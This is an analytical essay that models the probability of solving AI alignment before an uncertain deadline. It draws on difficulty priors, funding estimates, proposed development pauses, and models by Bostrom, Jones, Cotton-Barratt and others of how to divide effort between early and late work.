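Cotton-Barratt suggested generating artificial data sets to find out where the logarithmic approximation breaks down. Researchers can run a better test with AI systems by giving them real problems and counting the attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave language models many independent attempts at each of a set of mathematics and coding problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The negative logarithm of the share of problems solved fell as a power law in the number of attempts. Once a model solves most of the problems, this quantity nearly equals the share still unsolved.

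Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this power law is odd, because the chance of failure on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance within 500.

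Schaeffer and colleagues trace the power law to the spread of difficulty. Easy problems are solved quickly, so after many attempts most unsolved problems have tiny chances of success. The researchers prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near a success chance of p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). A problem with chance p takes about 1/p attempts, so this means that difficulty, measured in attempts, has a Pareto tail with exponent b.

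They also analyze a log-uniform spread of success chances. The lowest chance in this spread is above zero, so the unsolved share eventually falls almost exponentially rather than as a power law. Before then, the share of problems solved rises by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in attempts, as the logarithmic law predicts. In the table, the log-uniform spread runs from a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt to certainty, and the Pareto tail has an exponent of 0.15.

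| Attempts per problem | One problem with a 1% chance per attempt | Share solved, log-uniform spread | Share solved, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 13% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% | 35% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% | 53% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 80% | 67% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 98% | 77% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 83% |

The two spreads are nearly indistinguishable up to 100 attempts, so a short experiment can't show which is right. Schaeffer and colleagues used longer experiments, in which Pythia, a family of small language models, tried 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The success chances fitted curves with a power-law tail, so for that benchmark and those models, the Pareto shape describes the hardest problems better than the log-uniform one.

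Such experiments measure the hardest problems least accurately. A model that fails a problem 10,000 times might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving it per attempt, or no chance at all. Schaeffer and colleagues count how many problems fall below the limit of measurement and fit a curve that puts the same share below it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the standard method's error. It still can't show whether the model could ever solve a particular unsolved problem.

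Independent attempts also differ from a research programme because each one starts afresh, whereas researchers learn from failure and build on partial results. Repeated sampling is good evidence that, when problems vary widely in difficulty, the success rate across a collection can rise smoothly even if success on each problem is abrupt, but it is much weaker evidence about the returns to human research on one hard problem.

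Many developers plot benchmark scores against the logarithm of computing power and get a nearly straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the line can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. Over a wide enough range, the plot is an S-curve that looks straight in the middle. Many spreads of difficulty, including the log-normal, give such a curve, so a straight middle section doesn't favour the log-uniform spread in particular. Forethought adds that it's hard to tell from such a chart whether a model is reasoning better or just doing the equivalent of more brute-force attempts.

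The slope of the line also depends on how the problems were chosen. The field in the earlier example has 40 problems, ten in each of four tenfold bands of difficulty. If a benchmark designer drops the ten easiest as trivial and the ten hardest as hopeless, 20 problems remain in two bands. Each tenfold increase in effort per problem still solves ten more problems, but these are now 50% of the benchmark instead of 25% of the field. Estimating a field's returns from a benchmark therefore requires knowing which problems its designers left out.

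Open problems avoid part of this issue, because nobody can choose them by looking up how long their solutions took. The roughly logarithmic results on open integer-sequence conjectures, described earlier, are the closest match to the model's prediction, since the problems were unsolved and the testers knew the cost. But people still selected the conjectures, and each one that remained unsolved gives only a minimum for its difficulty.

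Difficulty for an AI system may also differ from difficulty for a person. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which the mathematician Timothy Gowers had already spent considerable time. If AI systems simply worked faster than people, an estimator could multiply their hours by a constant and keep the same prior. But if some problems that are hard for people are easy for AI systems, and vice versa, no single constant would work, and the spread of difficulty that people have faced may be a poor guide to the spread that AI systems will face.

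## Estimating the chance that alignment is solved by a deadline

Unlike the Goldbach conjecture, alignment probably has a deadline, a date after which a solution comes too late to help. If companies build AI systems that nobody can control, a method that would have kept them under control is worth little a year later. The chance of solving alignment in time therefore depends on both how hard the problem is and how fast effort accumulates.

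### Adding a deadline to the formula

After failure up to a total effort of z, the chance of success by a larger total z₁ is ln(z₁/z)/ln(y/z). The deadline matters only because it limits z₁. If total effort grows at a continuous rate g, it reaches z × e^(gT) after T years, so ln(z₁/z) is just g × T:

**chance of success within T years = g × T / ln(y/z)**

In the running example, ln(y/z) is 6.91. If total effort grows at 25% a year, the field initially adds 2,500 researcher-years a year to its existing 10,000. The chance of success is then 18% with a five-year deadline and 36% with a ten-year deadline. Each extra year adds 3.6 percentage points until total effort reaches the upper bound, after about 28 years.

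If the field does 2,500 researcher-years of work every year, each year increases the total by a smaller proportion than the last, so it adds less to the chance that alignment is solved.

| Path of effort | Total after 5 years | Chance within 5 years | Total after 10 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2,500 a year | 22,500 | 12% | 35,000 | 18% |
| Total grows at 25% a year | 34,900 | 18% | 122,000 | 36% |
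| Total grows at 50% a year | 122,000 | 36% | 1,480,000 | 72% |

In the formula, doubling the growth rate has the same effect as doubling the time, but growth is hard to sustain in practice. After ten years of 50% growth, the field would be adding 740,000 researcher-years a year, which is only believable if AI systems do most of the research.

These figures assume that the problem is certainly solvable within the range. If the chance of that is 75%, the 18% and 36% fall to 14% and 27%. The upper bound matters less, as before. Reducing it from 10 million to 1 million researcher-years raises the five-year figure from 18% to 27%, and increasing it to 1 billion lowers the figure to 11%. The formula also treats alignment as a single problem, so it overstates the chance of meeting a short deadline if a solution needs several separate parts.

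The growth rate g in the formula is this year's effort divided by all the effort so far, which is easy to confuse with the growth rate of the annual budget. The two are equal only if the budget has grown at a steady rate for a long time. A young field with a flat budget can double its total effort in a year. If growth has been uneven, it is safer to project the total effort at the deadline and use the logarithms directly.

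### When the deadline is uncertain

Nobody knows when the deadline is, but recent forecasts put it close. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI development. That was about 15 months away when Jurkovic wrote in November. With 25% growth, the running example has about a 4.5% chance of success within 15 months.

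Such forecasts can move a lot when one assumption changes. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong contributor ronbodkin (2026), models how quickly AI systems speed up AI research. Its baseline date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work is February 2029. The date moves to June 2027 if AI systems improve as quickly at judging whether a measured improvement is real as they do at other research judgements. The first date was 27 months away and the second was seven, so the chance of solving alignment in time is 8% with the first date and 2% with the second.

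The right way to handle this uncertainty is to calculate the chance of success for each possible deadline and then average, weighting each by its probability. Suppose an estimator gives a 40% chance to a deadline in one year, 40% to three years and 20% to ten years:

| Deadline | Probability | Chance of success, total grows at 25% a year | Chance of success, constant 2,500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
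| 1 year | 40% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 3 years | 40% | 11% | 8.1% |
| 10 years | 20% | 36% | 18% |
| Weighted average | | 13% | 8.2% |

With steady growth, the chance of success rises linearly with time, so the estimator can simply use the mean deadline of 3.6 years. Using the median of three years would give 11%, which is too low. With constant effort, using the mean gives 9.3%, which is slightly too high because later years add less to the chance of success than earlier ones.

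More than half of the 13% comes from the one-in-five chance of a ten-year deadline. This doesn't justify planning mainly for the late deadline, because the value of extra work isn't proportional to the chance of success and may follow an S-shaped curve.

The table uses the same growth rate for every deadline, which may be wrong. The deadline would probably be one year away only if AI systems were already doing much of the research, in which case they could do safety research too. If this multiplied total effort by ten within the year, the chance of success in that year would be 33% instead of 3.6%, and the average would rise from 13% to 25%. The estimate should therefore use a separate path of effort for each deadline. Whether companies would direct that much AI labour at safety is also a guess, and it affects the answer more than anything else in the table.

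### Dickens's 12% estimate

*Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Michael Dickens, 24 March 2026) estimates the chance that alignment is solved in time, though its main purpose is to compare alignment research with research on making AI systems good for animals. The model assumes that solving alignment will cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 75% probability that the cost falls in the upper half of that range on a logarithmic scale (about $32 billion to $1 trillion). It defines the chance of success as the chance that total investment in alignment exceeds this cost, which it puts at 12%. The deadline affects only the investment figure, which excludes money that arrives too late.

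If each half of the range is log-uniform and total investment is a fixed sum, a 12% chance corresponds to an investment of about $5 billion. An ordinary log-uniform prior over the same range would give $5 billion about a 24% chance of being enough. Tilting the prior towards high costs halves this chance because the lower half of the range gets 25% of the probability instead of 50%.

The tilt is a strong claim because it puts half of all the probability in each tenfold band of the upper half, well above Cotton-Barratt's 30% limit. Someone this confident that alignment costs more than $32 billion has a view about the problem and should give reasons for it. Dickens may be relying on a belief, stated elsewhere in the post, that the current dominant approaches to alignment are unlikely to succeed.

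Dickens would intuitively have put the chance a bit higher, at perhaps 20%, but did not adjust the inputs to match. Reporting both figures is more informative than reconciling them because readers can see the size of the disagreement. With the same prior, a 20% chance would require spending about $16 billion, roughly three times as much.

The 12% is also the chance of success before any money is spent. Suppose $2 billion of the $5 billion has already gone into alignment without solving it. Under the tilted prior, that first $2 billion had a 5% chance of being enough, so the remaining $3 billion or so has only about a 7% chance. This correction doesn't apply if the $1 billion lower bound already accounts for past failures.

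### How much effort alignment is getting

Estimates of current spending are too rough to show whether $5 billion is realistic. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for grant-seekers, lists what the main outside funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The totals are roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is an expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Another $350 million comes from doubling the amount Longview Philanthropy's website showed for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far.

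The total probably counts some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other. It also covers much more than alignment, including policy work and protection against biological and cyber attacks. Funding for alignment alone can be far smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports £27 million for its Alignment Project, an international research fund.

The bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be the largest part of all safety spending. Outsiders can hardly estimate this amount. For Google DeepMind, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives only the whole company's explicit spending in 2024, £1.3 billion, which omits most of its costs, including the computing power for its Gemini models.

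Estimating spending from headcount gives a much lower figure. The 600 technical staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would cost $120 million a year at $200,000 each, a fifteenth of the 2026 funding total. The two figures cover different years and different work, but both are plausible starting points for a quick estimate.

The choice between them greatly changes the estimated chance of success. In the running example, spending $1.8 billion a year for five years would raise the total from $2 billion to $11 billion and have a 25% chance of success. Employing 600 staff for five years would raise the total from 10,000 to 13,000 researcher-years and have a 3.8% chance. Neither calculation is quite right, because neither annual figure covers the same kinds of work as the initial 10,000 researcher-years.

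Growth rates are a little easier to estimate than totals, because an error that affects every year equally cancels out. McAleese's estimates of technical staff rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or about 23% a year, which is close to the example's 25%. But true growth was probably slower, because the 2025 dataset is more complete.

### What a short delay is worth

Postponing the deadline is an alternative to adding researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) because work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he proposed legislation that includes a speed limit. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more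 capable.

In the running example with 25% growth, each extra year before the deadline raises the chance that alignment is solved in time by 3.6 percentage points. A wait of 60 to 90 days therefore raises it by 0.6 to 0.9 points if it delays the deadline by exactly its own length.

A waiting period would apply to every major new model, so the delays could add up, though not in full, because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the combined effect with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland of that group made similar estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The two sets of estimates are not independent, since both come from the same group's modelling.

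| Measure | Estimated delay | Added chance of success in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in one large training run (Lifland) | 2–3 days | 0.02–0.03 points |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 0.4 points |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | 1.2 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months | 1.1–1.5 points |
| One to two extra years | 1–2 years | 3.6–7.2 points |

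The first row shows why the length of a pause is a poor guide to its value. A company that postpones one training run but continues the rest of its research barely delays the deadline. Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day wait.

Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland disagrees. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and doubts that people are a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up the research.

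The running example with 25% growth is closer to Lifland's view, because two extra years add only 7 percentage points. Amodei's view requires either that alignment is much nearer to a solution than the prior suggests, or that effort grows much faster in the extra time. If AI researchers multiplied total effort by ten in a year, that year would add 33 points and a 60- to 90-day delay would add about 5 to 8. The proposed wait might help effort grow faster, because it restricts only work on making future models more capable, and safety researchers could presumably use the new model at once.

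Even the smaller figures aren't negligible when compared with the cost of buying the same amount of research. After five years of 25% growth, total effort is about 35,000 researcher-years, and another 60 days would add about 1,500. Buying those 1,500 researcher-years at $200,000 each would cost roughly $300 million, and a funder who wanted them before the original deadline would also have to find the researchers.

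### Risk that falls at a constant rate

So far, alignment has been either solved or unsolved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead models the chance of catastrophe directly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), safety work reduces this chance by a constant percentage each year. If the initial risk is p₀ and the continuous rate of reduction is r, the risk from launching after t years is:

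**risk at launch = p₀ × e^(−rt)**

For example, at a rate of 10% a year, a 50% risk falls to about 30% after five years and 18% after ten. The risk falls by less each year and never reaches zero.

A Pareto prior produces this curve exactly. If its exponent is α, the chance that a problem is still unsolved when effort has grown from z to z₁ is (z/z₁)^α. If total effort grows at rate g, this chance is e^(−αgt) after t years. So if an unsolved problem always carries the same chance of catastrophe, Bostrom's r equals αg. With the exponent of 0.152 from the earlier comparison and 25% annual growth in effort, r would be 3.8% a year.

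Bostrom uses the curve to choose a launch date. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that a successful launch would extend survivors' remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. In his simplest model, with risk falling by 3.6% a year, it is best to launch immediately if the initial risk is 20% and to wait about six years if it is 50%.

That willingness to accept risk comes from counting only the interests of people alive today, a restriction Bostrom chose for this paper. He notes earlier work, including his own, in which very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations. His risk curve doesn't depend on this choice, so a reader can reject his launch dates and still use the curve.

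Bostrom doubts that safety progress will be steady. Until the first fully capable systems exist, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have a fully capable system, they can test it under controlled conditions, change it and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pace before the system existed, and finally very slow progress.

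If he is right, the value of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. If a 60-day pause just after a capable system appears let researchers achieve as much as all previous work combined, it would double total effort. In the running example, that would raise the chance of solving alignment by the deadline by 10 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 60 days of ordinary growth.

This is a good argument for saving some ability to pause until late, but it is a weak basis for a numerical estimate because Bostrom assumes the stages rather than measuring them. The burst also helps only if the developer stops to use it. Bostrom notes that the leading company could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but that the lead is currently only a few months and it isn't clear who has it.

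### Risk that spending can't remove

Jones, the economist whose equation Erdil and colleagues use to study research productivity, relates risk to money instead of time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he divides the risk into a part that spending can remove and a part that it can't:

**remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−k × spending)**

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and k measures how effective spending is. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With these values, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

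The floor of unremovable risk corresponds to the chance that alignment is impossible or harder than the upper bound. Jones's curve has a different shape above the floor, because each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining removable risk, which makes returns nearly linear at first. In his baseline, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years removes 6.7% of the removable risk, and spending 2% removes 12.9%, almost twice as much.

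The table compares the three curves, with Jones's and Bostrom's adapted to the running example. The comparison assumes that total effort grows at 25% a year, that all three curves start falling at the same rate, and that effort can remove at most half of the risk in Jones's curve. Each figure is the share of the starting risk that remains, if an unsolved problem always carries the same risk.

| Years from now | Log-uniform prior | Constant relative rate (Bostrom) | Removable and unremovable risk (Jones) |
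|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 83% | 74% |
| 10 | 64% | 70% | 52% |
| 20 | 28% | 48% | 50% |

The log-uniform and Bostrom curves are almost the same for the first five years, so someone with a short deadline can use either. After 20 years, the log-uniform prior gives a much higher chance that alignment is solved, because total effort is getting close to the prior's upper bound. Jones's curve falls fastest at first, because effort grows exponentially and returns don't diminish much until most of the removable risk is gone, and then it levels off at its floor.

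Dickens's and Jones's starting rates wouldn't match if each used their own numbers. If outside funders gave $1.8 billion a year for ten years, the total of $18 billion would have a 21% chance of solving alignment under Dickens's prior. US GDP is about $29 trillion a year, so in Jones's baseline the same $18 billion would remove about 0.04% of the removable risk.

This disagreement is about how much the first few billion dollars can achieve, and neither model includes evidence on that. Jones sets the effectiveness of spending by asking what a whole year's GDP would achieve, then uses a curve that makes the first dollars only slightly more effective than the average. If returns are closer to logarithmic, early spending could achieve far more than his baseline implies, and the best budget might be smaller. Across his simulations, which use a wide range of parameter values, the optimal budget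 averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

Jones shows why a small change in the chance of success can be worth a lot. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. If failing to solve alignment in time carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, a 60-day delay that raised the chance of success by 0.6 percentage points would lower each person's risk of death by 0.06 points, which is worth about $6,000 per American. An estimator would have to subtract what people lose by getting the benefits of AI 60 days later.

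### Solutions that become obsolete

The formula assumes that once effort reaches the threshold, the problem is solved for good. This holds for proofs, but an alignment method that works on today's systems may fail on a later design.

Suppose any solution has a 10% chance a year of becoming obsolete, and researchers don't find a replacement. With 25% growth, the chance of having a working solution in five years falls from 18% to 14%, and the chance in ten years falls from 36% to 23%. The ten-year chance falls more because a solution found in the second year has to keep working for another eight.

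Research can also become obsolete before the problem is solved. If a field adds a constant 2,500 researcher-years a year but a tenth of its accumulated work becomes obsolete every year, the useful total can never rise above 25,000 researcher-years, because at that point the field loses as much as it gains. The chance of success then never exceeds 13%, however late the deadline, so a delay adds very little unless effort also grows. Work on general principles, which might survive a change of design, would be worth more than the formula suggests.

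### Work that can't be done in parallel

A thousand people working for one year and 100 people working for ten both supply 1,000 researcher-years, but they may not achieve the same things. Some experiments take a long time, and some ideas depend on earlier ones. *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (Dickens, 2026) lists foundational research and new theoretical approaches to alignment as examples of slow work that makes sense mainly if superintelligence is far away.

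Under the formula, a crash programme that quadruples the running example's constant effort from 2,500 to 10,000 researcher-years a year raises the chance of success within five years from 12% to 26%. If quadrupling the staff only doubles what they achieve, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, the chance rises to 18%.

A minimum time to reach a solution is worse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that any solution requires eight years of sequential steps, whatever the budget. With 25% growth, this halves the chance of success within five years, from 18% to 9%, but leaves the ten-year chance at 36%. More hiring could not recover the lost 9 points, but extending the deadline to eight years would. For work of this kind, a delay can therefore be far more valuable than the usual 3.6 points a year.

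### Solutions that nobody can confirm

A solution helps only if developers recognise it and use it before the deadline. If checking and adopting it takes a year, researchers have a year less to find it, and the chance of success within five years in the running example falls from 18% to 14.5%.

Checks can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a test approves 90% of real solutions and 10% of false ones, and the method developers submit has an 18% chance of being a real solution. A method that passes then has about a two-thirds chance of being real. If developers without a real solution can submit five different methods, and the test's errors are independent, at least one false solution will pass 41% of the time. The chance that a passing solution is real then falls to about one-third.

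Bostrom includes imperfect tests in one of his models. A system with a 10% risk of causing catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time, and one with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. Such tests are good at exposing terrible systems but poor at telling these two apart. If the risk stayed the same throughout, it would take 20 passes in a row to favour a 10% risk over a 20% risk by ten to one, and a system with a 10% risk would pass 20 in a row only 12% of the time.

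## Dividing effort between early and late deadlines

If nobody knows when the deadline for alignment will come, researchers have to choose which possible dates to work towards. Someone preparing for a deadline next year has to use methods that nearly work already, while someone preparing for 2040 can train students or try slow, foundational ideas. Logarithmic returns are a reason to give early dates more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. The field will have done less total work by an early deadline, so each extra researcher-year adds more to the chance of success.

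### Why early deadlines get extra weight

Suppose the field in the running example will have done r researcher-years of work by the deadline. As before, its chance of success in time is ln(r/z)/ln(y/z). One more researcher-year raises r by one, so it adds:

**chance from one more researcher-year = 1 / (r × ln(y/z))**

The value of an extra researcher-year depends on r, the total effort by the deadline, including work that other people have yet to do. If total effort grows at 25% a year, r is about 35,000 for a five-year deadline and 122,000 for a ten-year one. An extra researcher-year therefore adds 3.5 times as much to the chance of success if the deadline is in five years rather than ten.

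The table applies this to the earlier example of an uncertain deadline. The last column assumes that the extra work is equally useful whenever the deadline comes.

| Deadline | Probability | Total effort by then | Share of the overall chance of success | Share of the value of an extra researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 12,800 | 11% | 60% |
| 3 years | 40% | 21,200 | 33% | 37% |
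| 10 years | 20% | 122,000 | 56% | 3% |

The ten-year deadline still accounts for most of the chance of success, but the field will do so much work by then that one more researcher-year adds little. The formula also gives the same result whether the extra work is done now or in year nine, so work for a late deadline can often wait.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this argument to compare two kinds of AI safety work. Early work prepares for roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years, and late work for its arrival in 20 to 70 years. He left out later dates because present work probably matters less for them.

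The value of a little extra work on either scenario is the probability of that scenario multiplied by the marginal chance of success. The marginal chance is proportional to n/r, where n is the relevance of work done now. Relevance is below 1 if people working today are likely to pick the wrong questions. Dividing the value of early work by the value of late work gives:

**early value / late value = (p early / p late) × (n early / n late) × (r late / r early)**

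The formula leaves out the width of the range of possible difficulty, which matters only logarithmically.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without discussion.

| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early relative to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
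| Relevance of present work, early relative to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by the deadline, late relative to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Effort so far, late relative to early | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra early work was therefore about three times as valuable as extra late work, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

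This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built a second model at the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work. In this model, raising the total effort to date by 1% keeps the total 1% higher at every later date than it would have been. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whatever the total, so an early deadline no longer has an advantage.

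In the running example, 100 extra researcher-years are 1% of the effort so far. If they attract other work in this way, they add 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success for any deadline. If they attract no other work, they add 0.04 points for a five-year deadline and 0.01 points for a ten-year one.

The growth model therefore depends only on the ratio of probabilities and the ratio of effort so far. The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours late work by about 1.5 to 1. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and took the models as weak support for more early work. He was more confident that neither kind of work was hundreds of times more valuable than the other.

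Estimates from five to eight colleagues at one institute are weak evidence for either ratio. In the model without growth, combining everyone's lowest answers would favour late work by about 8 to 1, while combining the highest would favour early work by about 150 to 1. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The medians are also out of date, because "soon" then meant before about 2035, but the formulas are still useful with new inputs.

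A ratio of 3.3 isn't a reason to move all effort to early work. As effort moves, r rises for the early scenario and the advantage of early work shrinks. With the median inputs, the advantage disappears once the early scenario's total reaches about a third of the late scenario's, up from a tenth at the start.

When the field's total r is uncertain, the calculation should also use the average of 1/r, not one divided by the average r. Suppose the total by a late deadline is equally likely to be 20,000 or 2 million researcher-years. The average is about a million, but extra work is worth as much as if the total were known to be about 40,000. A real chance that the field stays small therefore makes late work much more valuable than it would be at the average total.

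Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would avoid preparing for AI to arrive soon because they feared looking foolish. If the chance of that is 1%, people who prepare for it have a 99% chance of looking foolish, perhaps after 20 years of work. He saw an opposite bias too, since people like close and concrete problems, but thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger.

### Which work should come first

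People can start preparing for a late deadline today, so the choice of deadline is tied to the choice of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that research on specific risks is usually worth more if people do it later, because of what he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade on AI safety may find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

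Other kinds of work also benefit from an early start. A field heading in the wrong direction loses less if somebody corrects it soon. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer when they happen early, and the effects of recruitment can compound. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Research with many sequential steps is another reason to start early, though he was least sure how many years it requires.

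Ord guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. At the time, experts in one survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. With 25 years or more to go, delaying research on a specific risk would do little harm. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is real, or that makes a young field credible enough to attract people.

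Cotton-Barratt's paper was partly a reply. Growth takes time to produce benefits. People alive near a late deadline can do the research for it, but only people working now can prepare for an early one.

This reply holds only if an early deadline is likely enough, and the threshold depends on how much research growth produces. Suppose that in the running example, a year of recruiting produces ten researcher-years of work if the deadline is ten years away and none if it is five, while a year of direct research produces one researcher-year in either case. If the two deadlines are equally likely, recruiting is worth 2.2 times as much as research. Research becomes the better choice only when the five-year deadline has more than about a 72% chance.

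### How fast a funder should spend

Funders face the same choice with money, which can earn a return until it is spent. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a model to find the best rate of spending. In the model, one funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion in the main case, and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Influence fades, and its price rises as competition for it grows.

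Research and influence together determine how prepared people are when AGI arrives. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, nearly flat when preparedness is low, steep in the middle, and flatter again once success is almost certain. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates.

The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022–2030.

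| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year and concluded this was too slow. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model in which funders should also spend faster when the date is closer, but its spending rate near the median date is only about 3% a year.

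The economist Philip Trammell, who studies when patient philanthropists should spend, thought Cook and Corlouer's general approach was sound for someone who controls the whole budget. But he said the model had mistakes serious enough to make its numbers unreliable. His example was how it treated a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is about to arrive, which lets the funder spend heavily just beforehand.

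In the model, the amount of research that money buys depends on spending raised to a power, which is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Because the powers differ, any comparison between the two periods depends on the unit of money. For spending of $100 million, the spending term is about 3 times as large before the alarm as after it if the user counts in millions of dollars, and 100 times as large if the user counts in dollars.

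The main results leave out last-minute spending, so this error doesn't affect them. But Cook later called that part of the model "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed corrected results. The percentages in the table are therefore not safe to use as targets.

Trammell's other objection applies even to a model without errors. A funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond. If one donor's early spending leads another to save, total early spending may hardly change. The problem is therefore a game between funders, which is much harder to solve.

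### When an S-curve reverses the advice

Cook and Corlouer's results also show how different an S-curve is from logarithmic returns. The funder's score, which is the chance of success with a small discount for later dates, is about 3% with $4 million of starting money, 4% with $40 million, 9% with $400 million, 32% with $4 billion and 67% with $40 billion. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in starting money would add the same number of points, but here the gains are about 1, 5, 23 and 35 points.

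A funder on the low, flat part of the curve gains little from spending a bit more. Cook and Corlouer find that a poorer funder should save to reach the steep part later, while a richer one should spend quickly to reach it now. For the same reason, it can be better to focus on late deadlines than early ones, because effort may be too low to achieve much by the early date.

The next table compares the two shapes, with total effort in the running example growing at 25% a year. The S-curve is a logistic curve, with a chance of success of about 4% at 35,000 researcher-years, 50% at 100,000 and about 75% at 122,000.

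| Deadline | Total effort by then | Chance added by one researcher-year, log-uniform prior | Chance added by one researcher-year, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12,800 | 11 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
| 3 years | 21,200 | 7 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| 5 years | 34,900 | 4 in a million | 1.8 in a million |
| 10 years | 122,000 | 1.2 in a million | 9.4 in a million |
| 15 years | 425,000 | 0.3 in a million | Almost none |

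With the same 40%, 40% and 20% probabilities as before, the ten-year deadline now accounts for 75% of the value of an extra researcher-year, up from 3%, so the advice reverses. It would reverse again for a 15-year deadline, because the field would almost certainly have succeeded by then without help.

The best division also depends on the size of the budget. If the deadline is five years away, a single researcher-year adds little under the S-curve. But a programme of 50,000 researcher-years would raise the chance of success from 4% to 32%, and each researcher-year in it would add, on average, about three times as much as the first. So a large funder might sensibly support work on an early deadline that small donors should not.

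An estimator should check what the S-curve implies about difficulty before following it. The curve in the table puts 90% of the probability between 41,000 and 159,000 researcher-years, a factor of less than four, and anyone who believes that doesn't need a log-uniform prior. A broader S-curve doesn't have the same effect. The log-normal prior used earlier, for example, is steepest below 100 researcher-years, a point the field passed long ago.

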